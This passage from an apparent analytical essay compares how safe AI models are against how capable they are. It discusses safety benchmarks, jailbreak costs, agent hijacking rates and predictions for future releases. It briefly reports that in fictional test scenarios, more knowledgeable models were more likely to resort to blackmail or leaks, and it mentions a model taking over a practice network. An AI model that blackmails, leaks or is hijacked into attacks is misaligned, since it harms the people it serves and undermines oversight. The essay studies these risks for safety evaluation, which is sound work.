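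The usual reply is that an attacker needs more than a willing model. Access is a short-lived obstacle, since Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year. Skill is a larger obstacle. Kimi K3 took over a practice network, but the network was undefended, the testers had given the model a way in, and there was no penalty for setting off an alarm. A biological weapon would also require materials and laboratory skill.

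Defenders can use the same models. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, argues that systems able to stop one attack can go on to stop millions. Papadatos thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. The Firefox result partly supports Papadatos, since the attacker only has to move faster than the next browser update. It also suggests that shipping fixes sooner would help.

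Access, skill and defence affect how much harm follows from a model with weak safeguards. But average improvement across models doesn't protect people from a determined attacker, who will ignore the models that improved. It helps more against casual misuse. Most people who used Grok to make undressed images of women were pressing a button in an app they already had open, and many would probably not have bothered to install an open-weight model. Each popular product's safeguards therefore matter separately for this kind of misuse.

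### Whether capability brings safety with it

If more capable models were automatically safer, lagging developers could catch up on safety by catching up on capability. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared safety benchmarks with general capability scores and found that around half of the benchmarks largely tracked capability and the amount of computing used in training. Truthfulness and resistance to attacks fixed in advance improved with capability, while resistance to attacks that adapt to the model was relatively weakly related to it. Measures of weaponisation risk got worse as capability rose, as one would expect when a model knows more chemistry and biology.

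Newer work on agents also finds a weak connection between capability and safety. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran several safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025, including AgentHarm, the test of openly malicious tasks on which Grok 4.20 did badly. Claude 3 Haiku and Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B scored almost the same on GPQA, which asks graduate-level science questions (33.3% and 33.2%), but on AgentHarm, where 1 is safest, Claude scored 0.81 and Mixtral 0.24. Across the 18 models with full results, the rank correlation between the two tests works out at about 0.1, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. At a given level of ability, a model's safety seems to depend a great deal on who made it.

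Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had the safest score on AgentHarm, 0.89, and was one of the weakest models on GPQA. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails can score as safe. If a developer makes such a model more capable without improving its refusals, the model's safety score may fall. In a separate test with fictional scenarios, more knowledgeable models were more likely to resort to blackmail or leaks (a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and safe behaviour).

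A benchmark's scoring rule can also create a correlation between safety and capability. On R-Judge, which asks a model to spot unsafe behaviour in records of other agents' work, the official score correlated at 0.76 with general knowledge. The share of harmless records that a model correctly cleared correlated at only 0.16. The official score is also easy to game, since answering "unsafe" every time beats five of the 21 models tested. Wang and colleagues ran each model once per benchmark and call their analysis exploratory, so the exact correlations may not hold for newer models. AISI also found a weak link, with capability explaining about a tenth of the variation in robustness.

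As models become more capable, lagging developers will therefore probably score better on fixed lists of harmful requests, whether or not they put more effort into safety. The added capability won't do much to protect their models from people who adapt their attacks.

### Predictions for the next releases

The competing explanations lead to different expectations, and the next round of models will test several of them.

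1. The next main models from DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and xAI will refuse nearly all plain, openly harmful requests in English. V4 Pro already refused every one in FAR.AI's test, so a good score here will be no evidence of narrowing.
2. The public jailbreak that worked on both V3.2 and V4 Pro will probably fail on DeepSeek's next model, because the publicity made it an obvious thing to fix. A skilled team will still find another within a day that works more than 90% of the time. If it needs several days, DeepSeek will have made its first clear advance against attackers.
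3. FAR.AI's cheapest attack on Grok should cost more than $58 next time, since xAI can add filters without releasing a new model. It is unlikely to reach the leaders' $14,000 in one release.
4. If business customers really push developers towards safety, resistance to agent hijacking should improve before anything else, because the customers are the victims. xAI would then have every reason to publish a hijacking rate well under Grok 4.20's 33%. Another Grok model card without the test would count against the argument.
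5. Developers will publish longer safety frameworks, but xAI won't restore numeric release limits unless a regulator asks for them.
6. An open-weight model will match the April 2026 frontier on AISI's narrow cyber tasks by April 2027, and will help with exploit work when nothing in the request sounds malicious. If none has matched it by then, the lag has grown to more than a year, and defenders have more time than the 2026 estimates implied.
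7. xAI's next public scandal will involve something other than antisemitic posts or undressed photographs, perhaps an agent acting inside somebody's accounts. A repeat of either old failure would mean that even the narrow repairs hadn't lasted, while two years without a new one would be good evidence that xAI had started testing its products before release.
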